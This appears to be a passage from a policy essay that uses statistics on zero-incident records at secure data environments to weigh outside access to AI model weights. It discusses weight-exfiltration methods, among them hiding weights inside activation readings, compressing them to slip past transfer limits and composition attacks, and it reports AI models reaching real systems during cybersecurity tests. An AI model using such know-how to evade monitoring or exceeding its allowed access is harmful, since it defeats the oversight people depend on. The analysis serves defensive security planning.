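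The arguments for secrecy mostly concern names, technical details and ongoing investigations. An operator could protect all of these and still publish a yearly count of incidents by type and say how each was found. NIH's list shows that a data holder can also publish the action taken in each case. Secure environments already log incidents and notify data owners or regulators of some of them, so they already do much of the work of compiling such a count.

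## What a low number of known incidents can prove

If a secure environment published a yearly incident count of zero, readers would still have to work out how likely incidents were. Surgeons had the same problem when keyhole surgery became popular and some reported series of operations without a death or complication. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them that a complication may not have happened yet, and gave a formula for how common it could still be.

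### The rule of three

Say each operation has a chance *p* of causing a particular complication. The chance of avoiding it once is 1 − *p*, and the chance of avoiding it in *N* separate operations is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *N* times. The larger *p* is, the luckier a surgeon with a clean record must have been. To find the highest plausible value of *p*, set the chance of a clean record to 5%:

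(1 − *p*)ᴺ = 0.05

*N* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*N*

The last step works because the natural logarithm ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three, and it is a good approximation when *N* is above 30. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* (Loke, Price and Herxheimer, 2007) gives the example of a drug trial in which none of 300 patients has a side effect. The true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100, because at that rate about 5% of trials this size would find no side effects.

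The rule gives an upper limit, and the true rate may be far below it. One known incident raises the limit only from 3/*N* to about 4.7/*N*.

### Allowing for incidents that nobody noticed

The rule assumes that every incident comes to light. Loke and colleagues therefore advise readers of a study that found no side effects to check how thoroughly the researchers looked. Trials that actively look for side effects, or use checklists, find substantially more of them than trials that use passive methods. Secure environments depend heavily on passive methods, such as researchers reporting themselves. Drug-safety guidance advises against using voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

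Ecologists who count the birds and bats killed by wind turbines correct for the carcasses they miss. A carcass may fall outside the search area, a scavenger may take it, or a searcher may walk past it. Huso, Dalthorp and colleagues (2015) point out in *Estimating wind-turbine-caused bird and bat fatality when zero carcasses are observed* that a search can find nothing either because few animals died or because the search missed the carcasses.

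The same correction works for data incidents. If an incident has a chance *d* of coming to light, called the detection probability, then the chance of a known incident is *p* × *d*. A clean record puts a ceiling of 3/*N* on that product, so the ceiling on the true rate is:

*p* ≈ 3/(*N* × *d*)

Halving the probability of detecting an incident doubles the upper limit on how many could have occurred. In a study of searches for animal carcasses, Huso and colleagues found that when searchers had less than about a 15% chance of finding a carcass, the estimated number of deaths clearly depended on what the analyst had assumed before the search. Above about 45%, the assumption hardly mattered. The same problem arises in data security, though the thresholds may differ. If few incidents are ever discovered, a record with no known incidents should do little to change either an optimist's or a pessimist's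 estimate.

### Five years at ONS

According to ADR UK, the ONS Secure Research Service has about 1,900 researchers working in it at any given time, out of more than 6,000 it counts as accredited. Five years at that level would be 9,500 researcher-years. Suppose, purely for illustration, that nobody knows of a serious incident in that time, meaning one in which confidential information about an identifiable person or firm reached someone with no right to it.

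| Share of serious incidents that come to light | Ceiling per researcher per year | Ceiling for the whole service |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 in 3,200 | 0.6 a year |
| Half | 1 in 1,600 | 1.2 a year |
| One in 10 | 1 in 320 | 6 a year |
| One in 100 | 1 in 32 | 60 a year |

In the third row, the service would have had 30 serious incidents in five years. On average, three of them would have become known, and there would be a 5% chance that none did.

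Nobody outside ONS can tell which row applies, and ONS may not know either. The public hears about fewer incidents than ONS does, so a lower row applies to it. If ONS noticed half of its serious incidents and published a fifth of those, the public would hear about one in ten. The second row would then apply to ONS and the third to the public.

The last column doesn't depend on the number of researchers. After five clean years with perfect detection, the upper limit is three incidents in five years, whether the service has 190 researchers or 19,000. A large service's clean record can therefore show that its average researcher is low-risk, but not that the service has fewer incidents than a small one. To show that serious incidents happen less than once a decade, ONS would need 30 clean years with perfect detection, or 300 if one incident in ten were detected.

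The per-researcher figure also looks better than it should if too many researchers are counted. Dividing by all 6,000 accredited researchers would lower it to about 1 in 10,000, but most of them were not using the service. Even 9,500 researcher-years is probably a slight overestimate, because the number of users has grown.

### Where the calculation can go wrong

The formula treats each researcher-year as an independent trial, but the 1,900 researchers share about 800 projects, and colleagues on a project share code and habits. More importantly, they all use the same platform. If a software update accidentally let everyone export files without a check, hundreds of people could take out records in the same week. For a fault like that, the evidence is five years of one platform, which is too little to rule out such a fault every 20 months on average.

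Some groups of researchers may also pose more risk than others. South and Corti, who work at ONS, say that about 55% of its users are academics, 25% are government staff and 20% are from companies and charities. If only the last group posed a real risk, only 1,900 researcher-years of evidence would be relevant, and the ceiling for that group would be about 1 in 630 even if every incident were detected.

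Controls also change over time. The ONS service began in a single secure room, and more than 150 organisations now access it remotely, so it would be misleading to count its full two decades as evidence about remote access. UK Biobank's 14-year record is even more mixed, because most of it came before UK Biobank restricted downloads.

The threat may grow even if the controls stay the same. A file that nobody could match to a person in 2015 may be much easier to match now with the latest AI models, and the 2015 copy may still be on someone's server.

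The number of incidents also doesn't measure how severe they are. If 99 in every 100 incidents expose one person each and the other exposes 500,000, the average incident exposes about 5,000 people, almost entirely because of the rare large one. A service could easily go decades without an incident that large.

The most serious difficulty is that *d* is an average over very different kinds of incident. Suppose a service notices every file that researchers post online but never notices a photograph of a screen. If the two are equally common, *d* is 50%, but the second row of the table still wouldn't apply, because a clean record would be good evidence about files and no evidence about photographs. Researchers could have taken hundreds of photographs without changing the record, and the true *d* would then be close to zero. An operator can't calculate *d* without knowing how common the hidden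 incidents are, which is what it was trying to find out.

### Incidents that deterrence prevented

Incident counts leave out people who were deterred, such as a researcher who thinks about looking up a politician's tax record but decides against it because it could end her career. A clean record might therefore mean that nobody was tempted, or that many were and the penalties stopped them.

The difference matters when an operator considers relaxing a rule. The operator could drop the penalty without causing incidents if nobody was tempted to break the rule, but incidents would begin soon afterwards if the penalty had been deterring people. The count of incidents before the change is zero in both cases, so a manager who says that a strict rule has prevented hundreds of incidents and a researcher who says that it has prevented none can both cite that count.

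Operators can at least count the attempts that a technical control blocked, such as when an output checker refuses to release a file of records. Fifty blocked attempts and no escapes would be much better evidence than no escapes alone, because the blocked attempts would show that the control was needed and worked.

### UK Biobank's 1 in 500,000

The same questions apply to the claim by UK Biobank's Oversight Committee that fewer than 1 in 500,000 participants had been re-identified without their help in 14 years. That figure is also too low, because finding no cases among 500,000 people supports only an upper limit of 3 in 500,000, or about 1 in 167,000. Even that limit assumes UK Biobank would have heard about every case.

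A bigger problem is that the committee divided by the number of participants. If no thief has ever tried to open any of a bank's 500,000 safe-deposit boxes, the bank can't claim that its locks fail less than once in 500,000 attempts. To learn how well de-identification works, UK Biobank would need to divide successful attempts by all attempts, and it knows neither number. Suppose 100 people had each tried to identify one volunteer, and UK Biobank would have heard about one success in ten. It could then have heard of no successes even if the success rate were about 30%.

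One in ten is probably too high, because someone who matches a leaked record to a neighbour has no reason to tell anyone. The *Guardian*'s single test, on a consenting volunteer, succeeded, which isn't reassuring, though one attempt is too few to estimate a success rate.

For a volunteer who wants to know the chance that someone has already identified her, the right denominator is all 500,000 participants, because most of them may never have interested anyone. Her estimate still depends on what share of cases UK Biobank hears about. If it heard about one in 100, the upper limit would be 300 identified volunteers. The limit could be higher still, because someone who matched the leaked hospital file against another database might identify thousands of people at once.

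Collins had been more careful, telling participants only that there was "no evidence" of such cases. Loke and colleagues warn about similar phrases in drug trials, such as "no unexpected adverse effects were seen", and advise readers to pay more attention to what such phrases leave out.

The committee's proposed study could estimate how often attempts to re-identify participants would succeed, whether or not anyone has tried, because it is meant to take account of rare diseases, remote postcodes and what participants post on social media.

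### Planted records and random audits

Ecologists can estimate how many carcasses they miss. Huso (2016) describes trials, run alongside the real searches, that estimate how long carcasses last and how often searchers find the ones still there.

A data holder could do the same by putting 50 files of invented records on code-sharing sites, marketplaces and forums, and counting how many its monitoring company found without help. If the company found 20, the detection probability for that kind of leak would be about 40%. The files would have to be as hard to find as real leaks. UK Biobank searches code-sharing sites every day, so a test with all 50 files on GitHub would have given a high detection rate, even a month before UK Biobank missed the listings on Xianyu.

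Random audits would help estimate how many institutions still hold data that researchers were supposed to delete. About 700 institutions have not confirmed deletion to UK Biobank. If auditors visited 60 of them, chosen at random, and found no data, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the share still holding data at 5%, or about 35 institutions, assuming the auditors could find any copy that existed. The committee's plan to start with the riskiest cases is a sensible way to find as many copies as possible, but it won't provide an estimate for all 700. UK Biobank could do both by adding a small random sample.

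### Commissioned attacks

In a commissioned attack, an organisation asks people to try to defeat its own protections, so it knows how many attempts they made and how many succeeded. *Intruder Testing on the 2011 UK Census* (Tudor, Cornish and Spicer, 2013) describes how ONS did this with its census tables before publishing them. ONS asked some of its staff, rather than outsiders, to act as "friendly intruders" because only people with security clearance were allowed to see the unpublished figures.

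The intruders looked for themselves and people they knew, and tried to match the tables with public information. They stated how confident they were in each claim. ONS had swapped some households between areas, so a claim could look convincing and still be wrong. Tudor and colleagues wanted more than half of the claims to be wrong. ONS used the results to review its tables before release.

One reason for the test was a 2011 High Court ruling against the Department of Health, which had refused to release small counts from its abortion statistics. According to Tudor and colleagues, the department's lack of practical evidence that anyone could be identified mattered greatly in the case. A test attack can therefore show that a control is too strict, as well as too weak. In another test, students examined records of reoffending before the Ministry of Justice put them online. They matched one profile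 to an offender named on a local news website, and the ministry removed more detail.

Both tests concerned data meant for the public. The Government Analysis Function says an intruder test may also be appropriate for surveys linked to government records. Infosecurity Magazine's *Census 2021* reports that a security company's review of the 2021 census included a team that tries to break into computer systems. The review did not cover the research service.

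The nearest example from a secure environment is the *Security evaluation checklist* for Data Safe Haven, the Alan Turing Institute's system. Testers create a user who has not set up multi-factor authentication and check that this user can't get in. This is a useful check on one control, but passing it is much easier than withstanding an attacker who is free to choose the method.

A proper test would give a hired attacker an ordinary researcher's account and a dataset about invented people. The attacker could disguise records as results, borrow a colleague's login or photograph the screen. Staff would not be told about the test. The operator would learn how many attempts worked and how many its staff noticed. The test would need a fair number of attempts, because if staff stopped 20 out of 20, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%.

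No operator appears to have published the results of such an attack on a secure environment, or a measured probability of detection. Grampian Data Safe Haven's trial of SACRO came fairly close, but no count of misses was published.

### Before and after a new control

Comparing incidents before and after a control is introduced could show whether it works, including by deterring violations. But new controls often improve detection too. When UK Biobank's platform reopens with output checks, staff will start to see attempts to export participants' records that nobody counted before, so known violations may well rise even as the platform becomes safer.

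UK Biobank could avoid this problem by using its archived logs, if they are complete enough. It could count the files of participants' records that researchers exported between August 2024 and April 2026, then count how many such files they submit to the airlock after reopening, using the same definition and allowing for the number of active projects. A large fall would suggest that the checks deter researchers. To find out how many of these files still get through, UK Biobank would have to recheck a random sample of the files it had released.

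## What the record implies for outside access to model weights

AI developers have already given copies of model weights to approved outsiders, and at least two of those copies ended up on the public internet. There is much less evidence about the alternative of keeping the weights on a controlled system where researchers can work on them. Most of that evidence has to come from secure environments for microdata, and some of it applies poorly to weights.

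### Copies that leaked

In February 2023 Meta released a language model called LLaMA under terms much like a licensed download. Approved researchers could download the model, according to a US senator's later letter to Meta (Hawley 2023), and CyberScoop reported that Meta decided on each application separately. The next month someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous forum. Copies spread by torrent, a way of sharing files in which people who download a file also supply it to others. Meta therefore had no single host it could ask to delete the files, whereas UK Biobank could ask GitHub to delete a repository.

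In January 2024 an unfamiliar model called Miqu attracted attention online. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reported that Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral AI, blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. Some users had suspected Mistral of leaking the model on purpose. The leaked copy was quantised, meaning its numbers had been shortened to make the file smaller, and it carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer work out whose copy leaked. UK Biobank's project codes served the same purpose in 2026, but neither method can prevent a leak or recover a leaked copy.

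The American research organisation RAND (2024) cited these two cases when it said that at least one leading model, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly. Yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025. Both can be true if "theft" means breaking in and excludes leaks by people who had legitimate copies. UK Biobank's claim that it had suffered no data breach seemed to rest on a similar distinction.

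Calculating a leak rate from two leaks would require knowing how many outsiders held restricted copies. Some outsiders still hold such copies. Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* require customers with access to weights to protect them at least as well as their own secrets of similar sensitivity, and to report any unauthorised access immediately. The required protection therefore depends on each customer's usual standards, and a customer can report only the unauthorised access it notices.

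### Security incidents at AI companies

None of the publicly known incidents at AI companies in 2026 is known to have exposed weights, but some are better evidence than others of how well the weights were protected.

In October, the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through third-party sales, HR and IT software and reached salary details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of systems, but said the startup never reached model weights, source code or customer conversations.

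This is only mildly reassuring. Cathedral was working under Anthropic's programme for reporting vulnerabilities and says it kept its access to data to a minimum, so its work can't show how far a thief would have got. Anthropic says its monitoring flagged "some" of the activity before Cathedral reported it, which suggests the monitoring missed the rest.

The same month, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data. A microphone in a meeting room would pick up conversations, so the case is more relevant to protecting ideas than weights.

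An earlier incident involved Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected testers. In April, a small group from a private online forum was reported to have gained access to it on the day Anthropic announced the limited release, and to have used it regularly since. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) credits Bloomberg with breaking the story, which rested on a source, screenshots and a live demonstration. If the report is right, the restriction on who could use the model failed within a day, although the group apparently did not have the model's weights.

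In July Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The incident is relevant to outside access because two organisations shared responsibility for one system and understood its setup differently. It has no counterpart in microdata research, because data such as patient records cannot act on other systems.

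Claims about what these incidents did not reach come mainly from the companies themselves. A company's report of "no indication" of theft depends on what it logged and how carefully it looked. The national security experts RAND interviewed warned that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### Trials of access without a copy

Developers can give outsiders fairly deep access without handing over weights. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company gave American and British government testers access to versions of its models trained to help without refusing, the scores that its safety filters assigned, and internal documents on how the safeguards worked. A developer can provide all of this from its own servers, an arrangement like the Luxembourg Income Study's job server.

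Some research needs more access than this. Finding out which parts of a model produce a behaviour requires reading its internal numbers, and finding out whether more training would bring back a suppressed ability requires changing the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing such work in a "weight enclave", an isolated part of a network that is itself cut off from the internet. Only tested and approved code could run in the enclave. The draft is a plan for developers' own networks and does not report on a working example.

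No developer appears to have published results from a system in which outside researchers worked directly on a frontier model's weights without receiving a copy. A developer could run a first trial with a model whose weights are already public, so a leak would do almost no harm. Hired testers could try to extract the weights while ordinary researchers reported which controls made their work impossible.

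Health research offers a partial precedent. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained a model called Foresight inside NHS England's secure data environment, using de-identified records of about 57 million people in England. The model stayed there, which shows that a secure environment can hold a large model as well as its training data. But the weights had to stay inside mainly because they might contain memorised patient details, not because a rival or foreign state wanted the model.

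NHS England paused Foresight in 2025 after family doctors' representatives objected to the use of records collected for Covid-19 research. The dispute was about permission, which falls under "safe projects" in the Five Safes, and keeping the model inside the secure environment did not settle it. The pause is not evidence of how well the environment would have resisted theft.

### Which failures carry over

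The evidence on shared logins is the most applicable to model weights. The hospitals in the UK Biobank case blamed unregistered people who had used colleagues' accounts, and researchers lend accounts for reasons that have little to do with what the accounts give access to. This assumes that outsiders would connect remotely. If a developer admitted 20 people to a supervised room, its staff could learn to recognize them, and the evidence from remote platforms would matter much less.

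The risk of disguised exports also applies to model weights if researchers can take out large files that they have made themselves. UK Biobank's platform had no check on such files, and a check for weights would be harder to design than one for patient data. A checker who opens a table of patients can see that it has one row per person, but weights look like any other long list of numbers, including the readings that researchers legitimately take from inside a model.

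Those readings can take up a lot of space. Suppose a model produces 10,000 numbers in each of 100 layers for every word or part of a word it processes. At two bytes per number, that is 2 megabytes per word or part of a word, and about a gigabyte for a single page of text. A researcher could replace some of the readings with part of the weights, and a checker would probably not notice. The simplest remedy is to keep all the readings inside the secure system and release only charts, short tables and text.

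Thiergart and colleagues warn that current AI chips cannot prevent "composition attacks", in which someone extracts protected information by combining operations that are each authorised. Checking each operation separately will miss the attack, as it does with differencing in research data systems.

The evidence on retained copies applies fully to any developer that sends weights out. About 700 institutions had not confirmed to UK Biobank that they had deleted their data, and there is no reason to expect AI laboratories or universities to be much better at deleting a large file that they may want again. If the weights never leave, the developer can delete old copies itself, but it still has to find them. When an outsider retrains a model, that creates a new full copy, and RAND lists less secure extra copies as one way weights could be stolen.

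Missed disclosures in approved outputs are much less relevant. A chart based on a model's weights reveals almost nothing about any particular weight, and a few leaked weights would be useless. A developer would worry more about results that describe how the model was built or how to remove its safeguards. Output checkers' published rules on minimum counts and on totals dominated by one or a few firms don't help identify such results.

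A developer that checks outsiders' results for secrets also has a conflict of interest. ONS normally has no stake in whether an economist finds that a school raises earnings, but a developer has a strong interest in whether an outsider finds its model dangerous. The developer could block an embarrassing result by calling it a security risk. An independent checker could reduce this problem but would need to know some of the developer's secrets.

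Late detection is also a problem for model weights, and the consequences could be worse. UK Biobank learned of the sale listings from a stranger, and the two leaked models became known because someone posted them publicly. In each case, whoever had the material advertised it. A state that stole weights would have every reason to keep quiet and run the model on its own computers, so the theft would probably not be discovered in any of these ways.

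### Attackers with much greater resources

Some states may want health or tax records, but no public evidence shows that a well-funded state has spent years trying to get past the controls of a secure environment. If one succeeded, the breach would probably not appear in the published records.

RAND's assessment of weight theft is largely about such attackers. Based on interviews with 32 experts and a review of past attacks, it lists 38 ways to steal weights and defines five security levels (SLs) by the attackers that each should stop:

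| Level | Attackers that the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Most professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Thiergart and colleagues compare the last kind of operation to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Their task force hopes to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, but is unsure whether private companies can vet their staff well enough for it without government help. Vetting outsiders would presumably be no easier.

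RAND's feasibility scores are informed judgments, not measured success rates. They are for attacks on an average technology company with basic security, and the experts disagreed much more about states than about weaker attackers. Still, eight of the 38 attack methods were probably feasible only for states. If a system withstood careless students and ordinary criminals, that would not be evidence of whether it could withstand those eight.

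Developers do not claim to be ready for the strongest attackers. When Anthropic introduced stricter protections in May 2025, it aimed to protect weights from non-state attackers. The policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also covers state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques, but not ones that develop new methods of attack. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a speaker guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. Companies may have improved since these statements, but in July 2026 *AI Security Priorities* called protecting weights from top attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security.

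The same Anthropic policy does not cover "sophisticated" insider risk in its protections at that level. According to the policy as quoted in *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, this risk comes from someone who has lasting access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. An outside researcher with direct access to weights would fit that definition even if she were honest.

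An honest researcher can still help a thief by accident. RAND's list of attack methods includes stealing credentials, bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job. Each approved outsider is one more person a state could deceive, threaten or recruit, and her university may protect her laptop less well than the developer protects its own machines.

### The loss from one full copy

Small leaks matter less for model weights than for microdata. The harm from a stolen patient table can be proportional to the share taken, since a tenth of the table exposes a tenth of the patients. A small part of a weight file is of little use for running the model, but a full copy gives a thief nearly everything.

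The thief also avoids most of the cost of building the model. RAND cites an estimate that training GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, cost $78 million. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand word-pieces. According to *AI Security Priorities*, a thief could also remove the model's safeguards and redistribute it. By contrast, someone who wants to use de-identified records to harm a particular person usually has to identify that person first.

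Even a very good record would be insufficient, because a single full copy of a model's weights could do so much damage. By the rule of three, five years without a known serious incident at ONS would still be compatible with a rate of up to 0.6 incidents a year, even if ONS detected every incident. That rate might be tolerable if a typical incident exposed one person's data, but not if each incident permanently released a dangerous model.

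### Why file size helps

Weights have one clear advantage over microdata, which is that they are much larger. Take a table with 500,000 people and 100 fields, each stored in four bytes:

500,000 × 100 × 4 bytes = 200 megabytes

If a secure environment lets out at most one gigabyte a day, the whole table could easily leave on the first day. A one-terabyte weight file would take 1,000 days, or about two years and nine months. By then the developer would probably have replaced the model several times.

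A long theft also gives staff more chances to notice. Suppose they have a 1% chance of spotting each day's transfer, independently of the other days:

| What the thief takes | Days needed | Chance that nobody notices |
|---|---|---|
| Table of 500,000 people | 1 | 99% |
| One-terabyte weight file | 1,000 | Less than 0.01% |
| The same file, compressed to a quarter | 250 | 8% |
| The same file, compressed to a twentieth | 50 | 60% |

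The last two rows show why compression matters. According to *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026), earlier research had compressed models by up to four times while keeping them accurate and quick to run. A thief may be able to compress a model further, because she could accept a file that takes much longer to unpack. The figure of 20 times is only an illustration, but the limit has to be based on the size of the smallest useful copy of the model, not the original file.

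It is also optimistic to assume that each day brings an independent chance of detection. If the monitoring software cannot detect weights hidden among legitimate readings on the first day, it will probably miss them on the other 999 days too.

A daily limit has to apply to the whole system. If each researcher had a separate limit of one gigabyte a day, ten stolen accounts could remove the file in 100 days. An attacker who gained control of the software enforcing the limit could raise it, which is why RAND recommends at SL4 that limits be built into hardware. Thiergart and colleagues propose a physical limit on what can leave a weight enclave, designed to hold even if other protections fail.

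Someone could also steal weights without using the network, by carrying out a disk. The SL5 draft calls for using encrypted disks for any transfer that exceeds the limit, so staff would have to guard those disks too.

The limit also does little to protect small secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier assessment to the techniques used to build models, which can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. It notes that access to weights can reveal some of these techniques. An outsider could remember a design and write it down at home, just as an ONS researcher could remember a company's sales.

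The limit also doesn't stop anyone from using the model in place or collecting its answers. A gigabyte holds roughly 170 million words of English. An attacker could use that much text each day to train a cheaper model to imitate the original, a method called distillation. The imitation might be worse, but the attacker could make it without taking any weights.

A limit of one gigabyte a day is also practical only for a research system. If a million customers each received 1,000 words a day from a model, the answers alone would total about six gigabytes a day. A developer with a commercial product therefore has to keep other copies of the weights on systems with much looser limits, and a capable thief would probably target those instead.

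### The case for access and the case against

Supporters of outside access can make a strong argument that does not depend on incident counts. Both known leaks of restricted weights involved copies that a developer had given out, and a researcher who never receives a copy cannot post it online. Weights are also easier to contain than microdata, because the results researchers need to publish are thousands or millions of times smaller than the weights themselves.

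A developer could also supervise researchers much more closely than UK Biobank does, because it might begin with 20 of them instead of nearly 29,000. It could require them to work in a guarded room, review everything they export by hand and shut the system down if something looked wrong. The added risk might be small compared with the risk from employees and commercial systems that already have access to the same weights.

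The opposing argument is that secure environments have rarely faced attackers who were both determined and capable. The people blamed in the UK Biobank case apparently needed only a colleague's login and a renamed file, so stealing data from a platform with no airlock can take little skill. Operators with better controls have not published tests against a realistic attacker, so their lack of reported breaches does not show how well they would withstand an attack by a state.

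Outside research on weights would also favour an attacker more than most work on microdata does. Researchers would want to run unusual code very close to the protected file, and a strict rule on approved code might prevent their experiments. If someone gained control of the system holding the weights, as users of Australia's remote server tried to do with that system, a limit on outgoing data might be the only protection left.

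The choice between these arguments depends mainly on which attacker the developer is worried about. The record gives good reason to prefer access inside a secure environment to sending out copies, because the most common leaks come from carelessness and opportunism. It provides very little evidence about whether a secure environment could keep out a capable state. But if a state can already take the weights from the developer's commercial servers, refusing access to 20 outside researchers would not protect the weights. Outside access would add much more risk once the developer had secured its other copies, because a poorly protected research system could then become the easiest place to steal the weights.
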